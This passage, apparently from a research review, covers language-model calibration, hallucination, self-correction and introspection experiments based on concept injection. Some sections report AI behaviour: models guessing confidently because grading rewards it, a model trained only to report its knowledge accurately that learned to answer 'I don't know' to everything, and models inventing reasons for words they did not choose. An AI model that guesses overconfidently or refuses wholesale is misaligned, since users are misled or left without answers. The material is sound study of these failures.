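Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations, or confident false statements, partly to pre-training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the data contain no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already made a version of this argument.

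The result applies to calibrated base models, and base models are often calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. A model can avoid hallucinating altogether by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

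Grading also encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Training models to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce models that guess.

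They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. Answering with 80% confidence then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6 points.

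This explains why a model would guess instead of abstaining, but it is less clear why the model would also state 98% confidence. Ordinary grading ignores stated percentages, so a model could guess while reporting only 10% confidence. The proposal also works only if the model's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If its confidence is the same for both, the model can respond to the penalty only by answering everything or nothing.

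Park and colleagues found direct evidence that learning to abstain is a separate skill from telling right answers from wrong ones. They trained a base model with R-Tuning, a method that teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. The model's score on the measure designed for that method improved from 14.7% to 92.8%, but its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. A negative d′ means the model claimed to know the answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

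### Training a model to report what it knows

Park and colleagues' own method trains discrimination directly. It makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Every copy answers questions and, in separate conversations, reports whether it can answer them correctly. A copy gets one point for a right answer and one for an accurate report. The method then shifts the original weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies and repeats the process.

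Both points are necessary because when the researchers initially rewarded only accurate claims, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. Its claims of ignorance were accurate, but the answers were useless.

With both rewards, d′ rose in all five small open models tested, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. This put them level with GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they answered far fewer questions correctly. The best of them, Qwen2.5 3B, still claimed to know the answer to about 31% of the questions it got wrong.

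The models might have learned only which topics are easy. To test this, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, then trained it to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, even though it had no training in reporting whether it knew them. General knowledge about which topics are easy can't explain this rise. However, the model's training covered only half of the fictional questions, so it may partly have been reporting whether a question looked familiar. That would still be information about itself, but it is cruder than checking whether an answer is right.

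### Predicting failure from activations

In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained a separate network, called Gnosis, to estimate the probability that a language model's answer is right, without changing the model itself. Gnosis uses the activations from the model's last layer and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It compresses both to a fixed size, so checking a long answer takes little more computation than checking a short one. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters, while the models it was tested on have between 1.7 billion and 20 billion.

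On competition mathematics, Gnosis achieved an AUROC of 0.95 for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.79, and a simpler probe that saw only the activations at the final answer token reached 0.86. On trivia, Gnosis reached 0.87, the token-probability score 0.64 and the probe 0.71. Gnosis also often beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model acting as an outside judge, but Gemini did better on mathematical answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, scoring 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85.

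Gnosis came close to its best accuracy after seeing only the first 40% of an answer, though it wasn't trained on partial answers. Software could use this to stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model. This early accuracy may partly reflect how hard the question was, rather than mistakes found in the answer, because Gnosis's input includes activations from the question.

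Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, marking the model's answers against the correct ones. They describe the method as self-awareness and say that it works "without external supervision", but Gnosis learned to recognise errors from those marks, which the model itself never had. Its success shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the model can access that information. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked on a model from the same family more than twice the size, scoring 0.93 on mathematics, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself.

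### Errors that leave no uncertainty

All these methods work best when the model is unsure in some way. But a model can also be consistently wrong, perhaps because its training data repeated a false claim or because it learned a misleading rule. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 more randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing.

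Suppose a model gives the same false date 99% of the time. The probability that 15 samples all agree on it is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. If the model gave the true date 99% of the time, the probability would be exactly the same. Researchers often summarise the spread of answers as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where p_i is the probability of each distinct answer. Three equally likely birthdays give 1.58 bits, while a date that comes up 99% of the time, with one alternative, gives 0.08 bits. The formula contains nothing about which answer is true. More samples measure the spread more precisely, but they can't reveal a shared error, just as more readings can't reveal that a thermometer is always two degrees too high.

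Token probabilities have the same weakness, because samples agree when the model gives one answer a high probability. Asking the model to check its answer may not help either, because whatever led it to produce the false date can also lead it to confirm that date.

In Lee's study, the 17-year-old had written the most formal and hedged of the three answers, and several models treated this as a sign of an older writer. DeepSeek V4 attributed his answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, choosing the 28-year-old woman in 25 of them. Across all three texts, its average confidence was 88%, but it was right only 23% of the time, worse than the one in three expected from guessing. Its answers varied, so this was not strictly a self-consistent error, but a majority vote would still have picked the wrong writer. Asking another model could have made things worse, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o also chose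 the 28-year-old woman more often than any other writer. A second opinion would have helped only if it came from a more accurate model, such as Claude Fable 5, which chose correctly in 33 of 36 sessions.

A probe can sometimes catch such errors because it is trained on answers marked right or wrong. If models often misjudge the ages of teenagers who write formally, a probe trained on enough marked examples could learn to rate the models' judgements of formal writing as unreliable, even when the models' activations show no sign of doubt. The evidence that these judgements are unreliable would then come from whoever recorded the writers' real ages.

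## Finding and repairing mistakes in one's own reasoning

A confidence score rates an answer as a whole, but to repair a wrong answer, a model must detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and correct it. Language models often write out their reasoning in steps before they answer (chain of thought), so the mistake is usually in a particular step.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its first three steps were correct. In the fourth it listed "credulity", "phone" and "ponderosa" but left out "hypochlorite". The fifth step gave all four words in the right order, so someone who checked only the final answer would miss the mistake. A model may also flag an answer as wrong without finding the faulty step, or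 fix it by solving the problem again without detecting the error.

### Early results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no outside signal that it was wrong. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and then answered again. On 200 school maths problems from the GSM8K test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

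Earlier studies had reported improvements from self-correction, but some of their procedures stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the official solution. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% under this procedure because right answers were never revised. Another reported gain, on a writing task, came from a poor first attempt, because the original prompt lacked useful instructions that the review prompt contained. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original prompt, the first-attempt score rose from 53.0% to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

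A fair test also has to account for the extra computation these methods use. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another scored 83.0% using nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

Tyen and colleagues traced the problem to finding mistakes rather than fixing them. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning on five tasks, including sorting words and arithmetic, and asked five models to name the first wrong step, if there was one. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. Finding the mistakes was easy for people, since annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where they were. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, accuracy improved on all five tasks.

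Google's PaLM 2 had written all the reasoning, so the other four models' difficulty was with finding mistakes in general, not just their own. PaLM 2 itself scored at most 24.7%, though the sample was chosen to include many problems it had got wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the errors in students' solutions even when shown a correct solution, so not knowing the right answer is only part of the difficulty.

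### When a second attempt pays off

A round of self-correction can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, so its value depends on how many there are of each. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h,$$

where a is the accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils.

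Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains 60 right answers and loses 35, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%. A model that starts with 900 right answers and has the same two rates gains 20 and loses 45, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even accuracy,

$$a = \frac{r}{r+h} = \frac{0.20}{0.20+0.05} = 80\%.$$

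Below 80%, this revision procedure helps. Above 80%, it does harm.

Zhang tested 29 open models on school maths, reading comprehension and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) tested five newer models and found that revision helped on every task when results were averaged across the models. In the table below, the two Llama rows use Zhang's counts and the other rows use those of Stav and colleagues. The break-even accuracies are calculated from the formula.

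| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading comprehension | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 100% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34% | −0.5 |
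| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 37% | +1.2 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because few of its first answers were right. Its initial accuracy of 17.4% on school maths was very low, though, so much of the gain may come from a poor first attempt, as in Huang and colleagues' writing task.

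Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on the logical formulas because their solutions are easy to check. The task is to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values in. Freivalds' method similarly checks a matrix product without recomputing it. Multiple-choice questions often have no such test, and on those the same model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt.

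Revising only the answers that need it would help. Zhang trained classifiers on graded answers to decide, from a model's first response, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5 7B on reading comprehension, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on causal reasoning, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, when revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%.

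### Self-checks that break more than they repair

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured the three abilities separately in eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The tests covered mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote its reasoning in numbered steps, judged whether its answer was right and, if not, named the first wrong step. The software then went back to that step and had the model redo its reasoning from there, repeating the process if necessary.

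Models located their mistakes better than the 2023 results would suggest. When their reasoning was split into numbered steps, they restarted from a point before any mistake in about 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for ordinary continuous reasoning. Restarting from such a point was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after a mistake. The researchers used three other language models to determine where each mistake was, and all three agreed only 51% of the time, so the comparison between the two formats is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

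The models' weak point was detecting wrong answers. When the researchers told them whether each answer was right, accuracy rose by 20–40%. When the models had to judge for themselves, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also about a third of right ones. Overall, they corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers and changed 10.9% of the right ones to wrong ones. By the formula above, those average rates would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 36%.

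Having the same model judge its answer repeatedly didn't solve this. Samanta and colleagues had each model judge its answer nine times and revise only if all nine judgements were negative. This reduced the share of right answers spoiled to 6.0%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers fixed to 3.5%, so the break-even accuracy barely changed, at 37%. The stricter rule made revision rarer without making the models much better at choosing which answers to revise.

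Samanta and colleagues found that a different rule did help. They went back to the original answer when the model called it wrong but couldn't find a mistake, or when the model used up all its attempts without accepting a new answer. These two kinds of runs had spoiled 51% and 77%, respectively, of the answers that had been right. With the rule in place, the process usually fixed more answers than it spoiled.

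### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to fix?

Stronger models have less to gain from revision because they have fewer wrong answers to fix. Their remaining mistakes might also be harder to correct. Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the error depth hypothesis and bases it on three models' attempts at 500 of the harder GSM8K problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected |
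|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors. According to the models' own classifications, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's came from faulty logic or misreading the problem.

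This evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of 30 errors, a result compatible with a true rate of 6% to 35%, and nobody checked the models' classifications. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku also date from 2023 and early 2024.

Stav and colleagues report mixed results for newer models. On open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed only 9% of its wrong answers, the lowest share of the five models. On multiple-choice problems from the same collection, it fixed 25%, the second-highest share. Google released that model in November 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

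Yin Li's results are better evidence that detection and correction are separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many wrong answers as it detected, probably by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5's detection rate of 81.5% means little by itself, because the study tested detection only on wrong answers and so did not measure how often the model flags correct answers as wrong.

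Locating a mistake helps a model correct it only if the location is right. The models that Tyen and colleagues tested improved when given the true locations. But when Yin Li gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku the locations the models had named themselves, both corrected fewer errors, and GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't check for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

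Tsui tested 14 open models on 2,047 problems, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. The self-correction blind spot is the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error moves into the model's own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is the relative drop in how often models reached the right answer when an error was in their own reply rather than the user's message, not the share of errors they missed. With a blind spot of this size, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error would reach it about 28% of the time when the same error was in its own reply. Two commercial models did somewhat better, with blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

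Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without training or any hint about what was wrong. The models could evidently recognise most of these errors but didn't normally check for them.

Models may find their real mistakes harder to recognise than planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message, where the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore explains at least that share of the uncorrected mistakes, but the models may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear.

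The model also never produced the planted errors. Only their position in the conversation marked them as its words. The experiment therefore tests how a model treats text in its own reply, not whether it has access to the reasoning behind that text.

### Two explanations for the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to a scarcity of self-correction in training data. Developers fine-tune models on polished answers, and in most of the ordinary fine-tuning collections that Tsui examined, at least half the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of these examples did not involve mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking rather than more mathematics.

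Tsui also compared activations within each of two models when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the user-error pattern made the models correct more errors in their own replies, although the text stayed the same. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, propose that models can check their own claims but lack "addressability", the ability to treat those claims as separate statements that they could reject. The researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note from the system's memory.

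The researchers tested nine models in 12 model-task combinations, with 30 problems in each. In ten of the 12, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama 3.3 70B on maths, the rejection rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the claim appeared as a memory note. The researchers had chosen problems on which the model had already failed to correct the claim, so these figures don't show how common the failure is.

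Repetition alone doesn't explain the effect, since repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the share of rejections by only 6.7 points. General warnings didn't work either. Telling Qwen2.5 72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered its rejection rate from 16.7% to 3.3%, while presenting the claim as a memory note raised it to 70.0%.

The experiment measured whether models named the error. Models often worked out the correct result without mentioning the false claim, and relabelling had no significant effect on final accuracy. But an unmentioned error can still affect the answer. In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5 72B had originally solved, the model adopted a false claim from its own reasoning in its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an outside source.

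Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues consider the word "Wait" incidental, because putting it before the repeated claim in a user's message usually added nothing. But Tsui put the word in the model's own reply, where it may work differently. The two explanations are compatible, since practice in correcting itself could teach a model to treat its own claims as open to rejection. Neither explanation fully accounts for the mechanism. A probe that Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues trained on a model's final-layer activations couldn't predict which errors the model would correct.

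### Reasoning models and training to self-verify

The models that failed in 2023 had little or no training in self-correction. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. This training often uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. A chain that contains a mistake can still be rewarded if the model corrects the mistake before answering, so the training can encourage models to recheck their reasoning.

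Tsui found that reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. The clearest comparison is Qwen3 14B, which can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. When the error was in its own reply, it reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the figure to 86.8%, so the model already had the ability, and the reasoning mode mainly prompted the model to use it.

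Reasoning models vary in how reliably they catch their own mistakes. In tests by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false claim wherever it appeared, but Qwen3 30B, with reasoning on, rejected only 53.3% of those in its own reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses finding that much of the apparent checking in such models has little influence on the final answer.

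Yuxin Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, in two ways. The models attempted mathematics problems, and a program marked their attempts against reference answers. One version of the training rewarded a model for solving problems. The other rewarded it only for judging correctly whether its own attempts were right, and used equal numbers of right and wrong attempts so that the model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict.

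They then had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to self-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Practice at solving problems did little to improve checking in the two smaller models, or made it worse. The largest model's checking improved almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at self-verification, so it is unclear whether larger models would show the same gap.

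Learning to check answers also helped the models solve problems. On six mathematics tests, the 7B model trained only to judge answers averaged 38.4%, compared with 38.9% for the version trained to solve problems, and it used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3%.

The self-verification training also made the smallest model's judgements useful for choosing among its own answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and combined a majority vote with the model's judgement of each answer. Before training, these judgements made almost no difference on three of four tests and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the other. After training, they raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three tests and left the fourth unchanged. All of this training was in mathematics, where a program can mark millions of attempts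 without human help.

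## Noticing changes in one's own internal states

The mistakes in those experiments were in the text, so a model could find them by rereading. Some faults may show only in a model's activations. To test whether a model can detect these, researchers disturb its activations, as in the OLMo experiment described earlier, and ask whether it notices anything. Because the researchers introduce the disturbance themselves, these experiments do not test whether a model notices a flaw it acquired in training.

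### Four criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to show introspection.

Accuracy means that a model's description of its internal state is correct. Grounding means that the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Internality means that this dependence runs through the model's internal activity and not through its earlier output. For example, if researchers make a model obsessed with one subject and it recognises the obsession only from the sentences it has written, as any other reader could, its description lacks internality.

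The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to represent the fact that it has a thought before or while it reports it. This is harder to test. Suppose researchers push a model towards saying "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the push. The answer is correct and has an internal cause, but the model did not represent having the thought before it said the word. Lindsey does not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly, but he asks models whether they detect an unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes".

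### A concept-injection trial

Concept injection means adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model. A trial has four steps.

1. Make the concept vector. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about bread", records the activations just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a list of numbers that represents bread:
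$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar a_{\text{other words}}$$
2. Add the vector to the model's activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:
$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$
The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model replies.
3. Ask the question. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
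4. Score the reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, checks that the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before it mentions the concept.

The order matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own words. In one trial with the concept "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word where it made no sense, and then said it did detect an injected thought. The reply counted as a failure because the model may have noticed the odd word rather than the injection.

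Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, these were a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections often went unreported, while strong ones dominated the reply, so that a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

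Controls rule out two simple explanations. When Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", it did not answer "yes" more often, so injection does not simply make the model say "yes" to everything. The model also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it was not claiming to detect a thought just to be able to talk about the concept.

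The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed signs of introspection. An AI system usually gets no warning that it may have a fault, so this result is probably a better guide to self-diagnosis than the result with the explanation.

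### Recognising words that the model didn't choose

Lindsey also tested a more practical use of internal information. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word such as "bread" as its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

The model could have worked out that "bread" was unintentional by rereading the sentence and seeing that the word didn't fit. So Lindsey repeated the test with the vector for "bread" added to the activations before the reply. The model then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it intended a word at least partly by checking its earlier activations. This goes beyond the blind-spot experiments, which showed only that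 models treat text in their own replies differently from other text.

The result also shows that such a check can fail when someone has altered the internal state that the model checks against. The model's answer was false even though it depended on that state, as the grounding criterion requires.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts injected at a range of layers and strengths. It separately measured how often each model claimed to detect an injection and how often the model named the right concept.

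| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Concept named correctly, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False claims without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These percentages leave out garbled and irrelevant replies. For Qwen, detection and naming worked best at different layers. There were few control trials, so the actual false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

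The wrong guesses suggest that the models detected a disturbance without identifying its content. Most were common, concrete, pleasant words, whereas a model with partial access to the content should make wrong guesses that resemble the injected concept. Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word, so it may have defaulted to its usual example.

Naming the concept correctly may not show that the model has access to the content either. The injected vector keeps pushing the model towards the concept while it replies, so the model can say the word for the same reason as in the "love" example. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected almost as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injections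 at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43.

Their controls were stricter than Lindsey's, and the results were less favorable to self-detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than that, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions can't explain the whole effect, but it probably explains part of it.

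The models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials where the model wrongly answered "no" and estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the activations at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers lowered it again.

### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced this process inside Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that approximates a layer's computation with many separate features, each responding to a particular pattern.

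Researchers found a group of features, called gates, that push the model towards answering "no". Gates are most active when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and each responds to disturbances in a particular direction. Together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "yes".

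To test this account, the researchers changed the gates directly. Restoring the most important ones to their undisturbed values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their disturbed values without an injection made the model claim to detect one in up to 25.1% of trials. Naming the injected concept depended much less on the gates. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim of detection to make it name a concept, restoring the gates reduced its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

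In public snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to reliably tell injections from ordinary trials first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Before this stage, the base model and the version fine-tuned on example replies often reported an injection when there was none. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate rose from −11.5 points before DPO to +9.8 points after it. When the researchers repeated the training with randomly shuffled preferences, the difference was close to zero. No single subject in the training data was essential, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning from comparisons.

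Rubin and colleagues found that a base model without preference training could pick out the disturbed sentence 89.6% of the time, which appears to conflict with this result. But their model had to choose one of nine sentences and couldn't answer that none had been disturbed. Preference training may therefore teach a model when to report a disturbance, using information it already has.

Chat models also learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, which could keep them from reporting a change they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that governs its refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. At these rates, about 90% of the model's reports of a disturbance would be correct if half the trials contained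 an injection, but fewer than 1% would be correct if only one conversation in 1,000 contained a disturbance.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that can be scored without another model judging free-form replies. The model reads ten labelled words while the researchers disturb its activations at one of them or at none. It must then give the label of the disturbed word or answer "none". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue. The table gives averages over six kinds of label.

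| Model | Right word named when disturbed | "None" when undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The researchers had chosen the 300 concepts that worked best in a trial run, so typical concepts would give lower scores. Llama also had a false-positive rate of more than a third.

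In all three models, the researchers found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A set of 32 "gate heads" affects whether the model reports a disturbance, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it names. The researchers combined the gate heads' output from a run with one word disturbed with the router heads' output from a run with a different word disturbed. The model named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3–5%. Resetting the gate heads to their undisturbed values made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location of the disturbance, so a model can contain this information and still report no disturbance.

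Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head made a meaningful difference, while Zou and colleagues found small groups of heads that did. Differences between the tasks may explain this, since naming a word's position requires the model to carry information from that word to the end of the prompt, which is what attention heads do. Both studies found that a model needs a signal strong enough to overcome its default answer of "no".

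### Clues in the text

Singh and colleagues argue that such experiments show less than they seem to. They also criticize a different kind of test, by Ji-An and colleagues, in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. Many of the labels followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical, so the model could have worked those labels out without access to its activations.

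Singh and colleagues broke this link by deriving the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. In another version of the test, a classifier given only the input words, before the model had processed them, did as well as the model. The original results therefore don't show privileged access. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection.

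### Detecting an injection or just something odd?

In a concept injection test, a model may detect only that something is unusual, not that anyone has tampered with its activations. Singh and colleagues tested for this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added tampering with the text as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

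Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They count a model's report as introspective if an internal change causes it through an internal route and the model does more than translate the change directly into words. This holds even if the model detects only that something is wrong. Singh and colleagues partly accept this, agreeing that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where a disturbance came from.

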